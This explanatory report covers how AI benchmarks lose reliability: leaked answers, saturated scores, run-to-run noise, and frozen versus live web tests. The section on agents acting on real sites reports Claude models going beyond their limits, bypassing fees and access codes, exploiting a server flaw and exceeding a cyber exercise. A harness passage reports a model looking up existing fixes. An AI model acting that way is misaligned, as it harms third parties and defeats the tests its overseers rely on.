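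A model might also be able to learn from the data. A developer could train a model to produce the published answer from the cache without recovering the question. This wouldn't happen by accident, because developers who collect web text don't process files of this kind. The method might therefore offer much the same protection as encryption, which is far simpler.

Storage is a smaller problem. For one older model, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 gigabytes. Compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes, but only by discarding more than 99% of the cache. Keeping 12% would still take 6 gigabytes. The method also suits single questions much better than conversations or agent tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

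### How the defences compare

Some of these methods work better together. For example, a builder could keep a set of dated questions private while it is in use, then publish it when the next set is ready. Models would have little chance to train on the questions before being tested on them, and outsiders could still check the answer key, though only after the scores were out.

| Defence | Protection | Realism | Outside checking | Upkeep |
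|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Weak, because copies lose it and developers can ignore it | Any task | Full | Almost none |
| Encryption with a public key | Prevents accidental training, but not a determined developer or agent | Any task | Full | Almost none |
| Held-out set | Good if the holder and the tested companies are honest | Any task | Very limited | The builder has to run or supervise every test |
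| Dated questions | Good until training data catches up | Limited to recent and often obscure facts | Full once published | Constant new questions |
| Generated questions | Good against memorised answers, poor against practice on the template | Usually low | Full if the program is public | Low, apart from checking difficulty |
| Open problems | Very good until somebody publishes a solution | High for research mathematics, but unavailable in most fields | Full where a program can check the proof | Solved problems need replacing |
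| Unlearnable dataset | Not yet demonstrated | Single questions only, for now | Answers but not questions | A translation for each new model |

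## Why do benchmarks stop telling the best models apart?

A benchmark can become saturated even if its answers never leak, because the best models' scores can bunch together for several other reasons.

### Why scores bunch together

Benchmarks may stop telling the best models apart because the models have mastered the task, but a score near 100% isn't enough to show this. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have come across these older flaws before, so it built a second set from flaws of the previous three months. The model scored 39% on those. The newer flaws may be harder, but the perfect score didn't mean that the model had mastered the skill.

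Faulty items can also keep scores close together. A model that solves only the sound items has a maximum score below 100%, as on SWE-bench Verified, and good models would tend to cluster just below that maximum.

A third possibility is that the models do differ, but the benchmark has too few items to detect so small a difference. With 500 items, even a 4-point lead can be due to chance.

Sometimes the best models score alike because they are about equally good. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

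A benchmark builder can often find out which explanation applies. Reading the items that strong models miss will show whether the answer key is wrong. Testing the models on new items of the same kind will show whether they have mastered the task or only learned the original items.

### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. It uses the term stagnation when the scores are bunched well below that limit, because a better kind of model might spread them out again.

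They measure saturation with an index from 0 to 1:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

The usual formula would divide by the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, so 500 items count as only about 22. They did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the usual formula would have given the largest ones tiny standard errors and very low index values.

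The discount can change a benchmark's label on Akhtar and colleagues' scale from "low" to "very high" saturation, even though the scores are the same. Suppose the top model scores 80.9% on a 500-item benchmark, which was the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time of OpenAI's audit, and the fifth scores 78%. With the discount, SE is about 12.1 points, R is 2.9/12.1 = 0.24, and the index is 0.94. Without it, SE is about 2.6 points, R is 1.14, and the index is 0.28.

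The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, whose builders regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. They kept 60 text-only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark.

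Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% had high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

Several popular safeguards made no measurable difference. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, and those with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, which probably explains most of the gap. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

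### How well the findings hold up

The count of 29 depends heavily on the square-root discount. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with all the items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. Their order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

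The table shows how the discount affects five benchmarks that they describe in detail. The last column gives the result of their formula when every item is counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
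| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

A difference is significant at the usual 95% level when R is at least 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or less. By that standard, LiveBench and MATH-500 can't separate the first model from the fifth, but LiveCodeBench can, even though its saturation is rated "high".

Some discount on the number of items is reasonable, because items are often related, but taking the square root seems far too severe. Miller's correction for related items nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which is equivalent to cutting its 2,500 items to about 700, while the square-root rule would cut them to 50.

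Akhtar and colleagues also report that larger benchmarks are less saturated, and recommend larger test sets partly for this reason. That finding is partly built into the index, because its formula includes the number of items, n. If the benchmark in the worked example had 50,000 items instead of 500, with the same two scores, its index would fall from 0.94 to 0.56. More items do help to separate models, but this already follows from the formula for the standard error.

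The result on private test sets is very weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If the 29 highly saturated benchmarks were spread at random among the 60, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four private ones was among them. So a simple count could not have shown a significant benefit at the usual 5% level, however well privacy worked. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) nevertheless list private test sets under "Myth Busting" in their slides on the study, as having no protective effect. A private test can also keep its answers out of training perfectly and still saturate because the models have become good at the task.

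The effect of age is uncertain too. The average index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group of benchmarks to 0.60 in the oldest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age had one of the more consistent effects in a regression that included many properties, though 60 benchmarks is a small sample for that kind of analysis.

Expert-written items plausibly have an advantage because experts can write harder questions, but this may only delay saturation. The study listed ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, among the benchmarks that had not saturated. On the *Results* page of ARC Prize, which runs the series, five entries from October and November 2026 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all score 98.5% on the first version.

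### Harder items

Benchmark builders usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they created Humanity's Last Exam because models had passed 90% on MMLU. The new exam has lasted fairly well. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, four leading models with access to tools scored between 57% and 65%.

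Other hard benchmarks have stayed hard for only months. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. Part of the rise may come from corrections to the problems, but most of it must be real progress.

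Very hard items are also expensive, so there tend to be few of them. The scores of 97.6% and 87.8% on FrontierMath's hardest tier correspond to solving 40 and 36 of 41 problems. If there were 41 problems, the lead of nearly ten points comes from four of them and isn't statistically significant by the usual formula.

A benchmark that no longer separates the best models can still show clearly whether a smaller model has caught up with them. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unstated rules, recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score between 97% and 100%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.8%.

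### More items

Adding items of the same difficulty helps only if the models' true scores differ. A tester who has only the two total scores needs about 1,500 items to make a gap between 80.9% and 78% statistically significant. A tester who has item-by-item results needs about 750 if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5.

Adding test items takes little work for school arithmetic but a lot for professional tasks. GDPval's tasks take an expert about seven hours each, not counting the time to grade a model's attempt. Adding items also can't remove a limit on scores caused by faulty items, because the new ones will probably have faults at the same rate.

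### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A researcher can combine a saturated benchmark with easier or harder ones instead of replacing it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

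C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. A computer estimates all three from the scores alone, and it can place an easy benchmark and a hard one on the same scale because some models have been tested on both.

The steeper a benchmark's slope, the faster it saturates. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML.

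For two models with ECIs of 165 and 170, the formula predicts scores of 98.4% and 99.4% on ARC-AGI, a difference few tests could detect. On WeirdML it predicts 82.7% and 87.7%. Because WeirdML still separates the models, it has more influence on their ECIs.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. It also warns that scores can shift when new results come in, and that the index overestimates models whose developers have optimised for the benchmarks.

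Combining benchmarks doesn't remove the need for new ones. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored 97% on everything would have no Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score. A single scale also hides differences between models, such as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that benchmarks may show which of two models is better but not by how much. This objection matters little for ranking the best models, but it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the ECI to argue that progress is speeding up.

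### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that builders decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark, and that leaderboards show the spread of the top scores as well as the best one. Akhtar and Reuel note that this matters most where regulators rely on a fixed list of benchmarks, because they often can't update the list as quickly as the benchmarks become outdated. A saturated benchmark with known faults is the worst case, since it can make people think a question about a model's abilities has been settled.

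A rule needs a sensible measure of separation. The square-root index counts models as tied too easily, and the measure in *Benchmark Health Index*, which rates 158 benchmarks, has the opposite problem. It counts two models as different if their scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst scores. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, which has 164 problems, one extra correct answer is enough to pass that threshold. HumanEval gets a perfect mark for separation, based on only four models.

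A better trigger for review would be an ordinary significance test on the top models' item-by-item results, repeated on a fixed schedule. If the test finds no significant difference between the first and fifth models twice in a row, the builder should first read the items they miss. Faulty items need repair, and a shortage of items may justify writing more. If the models have mastered the task, the benchmark can be dropped from comparisons of leading models.

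A saturated benchmark can still be useful as a basic check. *Benchmark Health Index* ranks GSM8K 140th of 158 and proposes keeping saturated tests for this purpose. If a new model scored 70% on GSM8K, something would be badly wrong with the model or the harness. For some safety tests, saturation is the goal, and builders should keep running them in case a later model does worse.

### Scoring consistency instead of single answers

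Another way to get more information from easy questions is to require a model to answer them correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, does this with 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Every model answers each question six times. The strictest score is the probability that all the answers would be right if we drew four of the six for each question in a family:

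family score = the product, over the four questions, of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct answers out of six, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. If a model gets three questions right all six times and the fourth right five times, it has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%. But its score for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

The top five of the 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their family scores averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

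The stricter score separates models better, but the margins of error grow along with the gaps, which offsets part of the gain. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on single tries, with a margin of error of about 2.3, and by 11.9 points on family scores, with a margin of about 7.7. Its lead over the second-placed GPT-6.2 Sol was within the margin of error on both measures.

A model can get a low family score by failing the same questions consistently, rather than by answering erratically. GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always gave the same result on all six tries at a question, so it lost most of its points on about a dozen questions that it got wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly. Kelly and colleagues describe the models as able to solve almost every family, but they count a family as solvable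 if any one of 16 answers is right. A model that always fails one variant and always solves the other three therefore counts as able to solve the family, but scores zero for consistency.

Questions that many models fail consistently could also be faulty. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Kelly and colleagues had checked that variant by hand, and a model from another company reviewed the wrong answers and rated only 3% of them as possibly defensible. But the human volunteers solved the originals and weren't given the variants, so we don't know whether the variants are as easy for people. Each faulty question could lower a model's score by up to 0.7 points.

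It is also unclear how consistent people would be, because the team didn't ask its human testers to answer the same question repeatedly or to solve the variants. Four people tried each original question without a calculator, and the team kept only the questions that at least three solved. Even on those, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models.

The 86% also doesn't estimate reliability in everyday use, because a question could enter the benchmark only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong at least once. The set therefore concentrates on known weaknesses. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects. People would see fewer failures if they used a model only for text, and might see more if they used it to read diagrams.

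## Can a realistic test be repeated with the same result?

If a model's score changes by three points between runs of the same test, a two-point lead over another model means very little. Scores on exam questions such as MMLU's are fairly steady. Scores on realistic tests vary more, because an agent takes many steps and the computers and websites it uses can also behave differently each time.

People mean at least three things when they ask whether a result holds up. A result is repeatable if the same team gets about the same score when it runs the same test again. It is reproducible if another team gets about the same score with the same materials. It generalises if the conclusion, such as "agent A is better than agent B", also holds on new items of the same kind. If a team never changes its computers or settings, its score can be very repeatable even though no other team can reproduce it.

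### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation in scores is the random choice of words. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. The score for the same setup could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. Attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

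With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single-run scores has a margin of error of 1.96 × √2 × 1.5, or about 4.2 points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points can easily be noise.

When a test is repeated, scores on single tasks vary far more than total scores. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the same model scored from zero to about two thirds of the points on one task, even though the software started in the same state every time.

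The prompt also affects the score, as it did when the layout-checking prompt helped GPT-5 on GDPval. Testers often try several prompts and keep the best, which is reasonable unless they choose it using the same items they report scores on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls using the same items for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest only for the final score.

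The choice of harness can change the cost more than the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web agents on live sites. The model scored 40.0% in one harness and 36.7% in another. That is a difference of 10 tasks out of 300, well within the margin of error. But the first run cost $1,577 and the second cost $246.

The access a harness gives an agent can matter much more. The coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. When Cursor hid the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Two teams could therefore report accurate SWE-bench Pro scores for the same model that differ by 14 points. In benchmarks with simulated customers, the choice of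 model to play them can also affect the score.

### The same model on a bigger computer

Memory limits can also change a score by several points. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic at first enforced these amounts strictly, killing any task that went over the limit even for a moment. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing for reasons mostly unrelated to the model.

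Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings. The share of tasks that crashed fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to the threefold level, the model's score barely changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Between that level and no limit, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks. Overall, the score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strict limit.

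One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, which exceeds a tight memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and do fine. The memory limit therefore partly determines which approach scores better.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that builders specify two amounts for each task, a guaranteed minimum and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. Builders should choose them so that scores are about the same at both. Anthropic also recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Its staff noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service was slower when busy, but they didn't measure the effect.

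Sometimes part of the test won't run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 334 of those 477, its score would be 70.0%. Its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Outside testers often use a downloadable model through a hosting company, and these companies don't all run it the same way. Some compress the model or reduce how much text it can read at once. The International Network advises testers to do a small trial run first, compare the results with published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy.

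### When the grader changes

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, compared how human graders and judge models scored the same recorded attempts by OpenAI's web agent Operator. Human graders passed 61.3% of the attempts. The judging system passed 71.8% when it ran on GPT-4o and 58.3% when it ran on o4-mini. Across three runs of the GPT-4o version, the standard deviation of an agent's score averaged only 1.1 points, so changing the judge model affected the score far more than rerunning the same one.

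This is a serious problem for long-running benchmarks, because companies update and withdraw their models. Once a judge model is gone, nobody can grade a new agent on exactly the old scale. Xue and colleagues trained a small model to pick out the relevant screenshots, and a benchmark builder could keep that model unchanged for years, but a commercial model still does the final grading.

Graders that follow fixed rules don't have this problem, because they give the same verdict every time. In *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, rules cover 229 of the 231 goals and agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of attempts. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, as often happened in the original version of WebArena.

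### A five-point lead, worked through

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 300 tasks, three on each of 100 websites. A solves 180 (60%) and B solves 165 (55%). Using only these totals, as many leaderboards do, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √( (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 300 ) ≈ 7.9 points

so the 5-point lead could be luck.

Comparing the agents task by task gives a smaller margin of error. Both agents solved 135 of the 300 tasks and both failed 90, so those tasks don't show which agent is better. Only A solved another 45, and only B solved the remaining 30. We can score each task +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.05, which is A's lead, and the variance is 75/300 − 0.05² ≈ 0.248. The margin falls to 1.96 × √(0.248/300), or about 5.6 points.

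Part of that variance comes from luck in a single attempt. Let's assume that part is half, or 0.124. If each agent attempts every task five times and we average the results, it shrinks to a fifth, or 0.025. The total variance is then 0.149 and the margin is 4.4 points. If the averages are still 60% and 55%, the 5-point lead now looks statistically significant.

But the tasks aren't independent. If A handles a site's calendar better than B does, it will probably have an advantage on all three tasks there. DROP's questions about a shared passage have the same problem. With m tasks per site, and a correlation of ρ between the differences on the same site, the variance grows by a factor of

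1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 3 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.6. This raises the margin to 5.5 points, so A's lead is no longer significant.

If the claim is only about these 300 tasks, the only uncertainty is luck in the attempts. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.025/300), or about 1.8 points, so A is clearly better and that result is repeatable. Whether A is also better on other websites remains open. Testing on more websites would help a lot to answer that, but more runs would hardly help, because luck in the attempts now makes up only a sixth of the variance.

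A tester has to estimate these quantities from the results. NIST demonstrated one way to do this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, using generalised linear mixed models. This statistical method splits the variation in scores by source and also estimates how hard each item is. NIST reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

### Frozen websites

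A test for web agents can use real websites or copies of them. *WebArena* (2023) uses copies of a shop, a discussion forum and other sites, which testers run on their own computers. Its 812 tasks involve finding information or changing something on a site. According to the paper, GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%.

The copied sites don't change on their own, so an answer that was right in 2023 is still right. But agents change the sites by placing orders or writing posts, so testers have to reset them before each evaluation, as *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) explains.

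The copies also preserved the mistakes. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a web agent, corrected 71 tasks with faulty labels, including one whose answer key gave 24 orders when the right number was 21. The grading rules also rejected many successful attempts. Xue and colleagues cite results for a set of attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of which people passed 55.1% and WebArena's rules passed only 30.8%, a figure that anyone could have reproduced by rerunning the rules on the same attempts.

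*WebArena Verified* keeps the copied websites and repairs the grading. It audits all 812 tasks and clarifies ambiguous instructions. The old grader often just searched a reply for specific text, while the new one compares values by type and checks whether the site's database changed when it should have. Agents must also answer in a fixed format with a code for the outcome, such as "not found" instead of the catch-all "N/A" when no product matches. With one test agent, the changes reduced wrongly failed attempts by about 11%. Because many WebArena tasks are variants of the same request, *WebArena Verified* also reports averages by template. It offers a harder set of 137 tasks that costs 83% less to run.

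Even frozen tests need maintenance. The Surfer 2 team had to fix WebArena's map site by hand to get it running. In February 2026, ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* announced much smaller files and a map that runs as one program instead of five. *Web$hell* (2026) used the corrected benchmark but reported results on only 789 tasks, because its team couldn't download a collection of Wikipedia pages that the other 23 require.

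A more basic limitation is that the copies are few, old and public. Developers can train agents on the same handful of sites for years, so a high score may show only that an agent knows those sites well. The copies also fail less often than real websites. Kara et al., in *WAREX*, simulated common website failures in three existing benchmarks, including WebArena, and agents' success rates dropped significantly.

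### Live websites

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 real websites, which have the pop-ups, date pickers and endlessly scrolling pages that copies often lack. Tests on real websites are hard to maintain. Before building Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated solutions.

If tasks break at a steady rate, losing 47% in about two years means losing roughly 27% a year, or about 80 of the 300 tasks. The actual rate may be lower, because some of the old tasks were counted as lost only because their record of which links to click was outdated, and Online-Mind2Web doesn't use such records. Xue and colleagues promise to replace broken tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs, which is a sensible but approximate measure.

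WebVoyager, an older benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 live sites, had no such policy. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 75 of the tasks had fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. Other teams had moved the dates forward, often without explaining how. Moving a date changes a task's difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach it. The revised benchmark uses relative dates, so a stay always begins 20 days after the test.

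The agent's location also affects the result. The sports site ESPN shows different sports in different countries, and many sites show European visitors a cookie notice that they have to deal with first. Most published studies don't report where their agents ran. Akkil and colleagues suggest running every agent from the same country.

OpenAI reported that Operator scored 87% on WebVoyager, while Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on their revised version. Part of the gap probably comes from the revision, which removed easy questions and required agents to stay on the named website. Xue and colleagues had found that an agent could solve 51% of a sample of the original tasks with little more than a Google search. Because the two teams ran different tests, the lower figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's result failed to replicate. Most of the team that revised the benchmark work for a company that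 makes its own web agent.

Live tests are not fully realistic either. Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites that try to block automated visitors, and its testers told agents not to use Google. It is still better evidence of how an agent would do on the web today. WebArena Verified is better for finding out whether a change to an agent helped, because its websites stay the same between tests.

### When an agent acts on a real site

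Agents that use real websites can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site, got around a fee or an access code to reach data, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

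In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

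While the suspension lasts, Anthropic can run WebArena internally but not Online-Mind2Web, so its newer models may lack the live-web scores that its older models have. One benefit is that agents without internet access can't look up answers the way agents did in Cursor's study.

Builders could limit live tasks to reading pages, but people also want agents to book, buy and submit things. Saved copies of individual pages are safe, but an agent can follow only the path that somebody recorded. Full copies of websites with simulated failures are probably the best substitute for now, but building them for 136 modern websites would be an enormous job.

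### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Among programming benchmarks, SWE-bench keeps its tasks fixed, while SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep adding new ones. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, explain that the hardest part of adding tasks is getting each old project to run. SWE-bench-Live uses an agent for this, which reads the project's instructions and tries commands until they work.

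The fixed set is good for comparing methods. If two teams use the same model in different harnesses, any memorised answers will help both, though not always equally. The refreshed set is better for comparing a new model with an old one, because the new one may have been trained on the fixed tasks.

Refreshing a benchmark only works if people can tell which version a score belongs to. The International Network recommends numbering benchmarks like software, with separate numbers for redesigns, small additions and bug fixes. Builders should also run older models on each new version, so that nobody mistakes a change in difficulty for a change in the models. Since companies withdraw old models, at least one of those reruns should use a downloadable model that the builder can keep.

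Logs are useful when a test cannot be rerun. The International Network recommends keeping everything the model read, wrote and did, everything the judge model wrote, and the exact versions and settings. If the judge model becomes unavailable, its replacement can regrade the saved attempts, which shows how much of a change in scores is due to the judge. Testers should also label each run as a trial or a final run, which makes it harder to report a lucky trial as the result. Publishing full logs lets outsiders check the grading, but it also reveals the test items, so builders with private tests may prefer to show the logs only to auditors.

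Outside evaluators provide the most direct check on whether a result is reproducible. NIST has started a programme that tests submitted models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But Anthropic points out that outsiders can't easily reserve computers for testing a model, as its developer can.

### NIST's draft guidance

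NIST's January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who run tests. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network built its own guidance on the draft and takes from it the principles that results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble actual use, and costs should stay under control.

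Giving every model the same prompt makes the results comparable but the test less realistic, because a customer would adapt the prompt to the model. The International Network's answer is to always grade in the same way, but to let prompts and settings vary when the purpose is to find out what each model can do at its best. That seems right, as long as testers publish the prompts and spend similar effort on each model.

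Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points NIST to research on agent reliability, which an average score can hide. If an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three tries 94% of the time, but all three times only 22% of the time. The 94% may matter most to a programmer who can check each attempt and discard the failures, but the 22% is more relevant for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.
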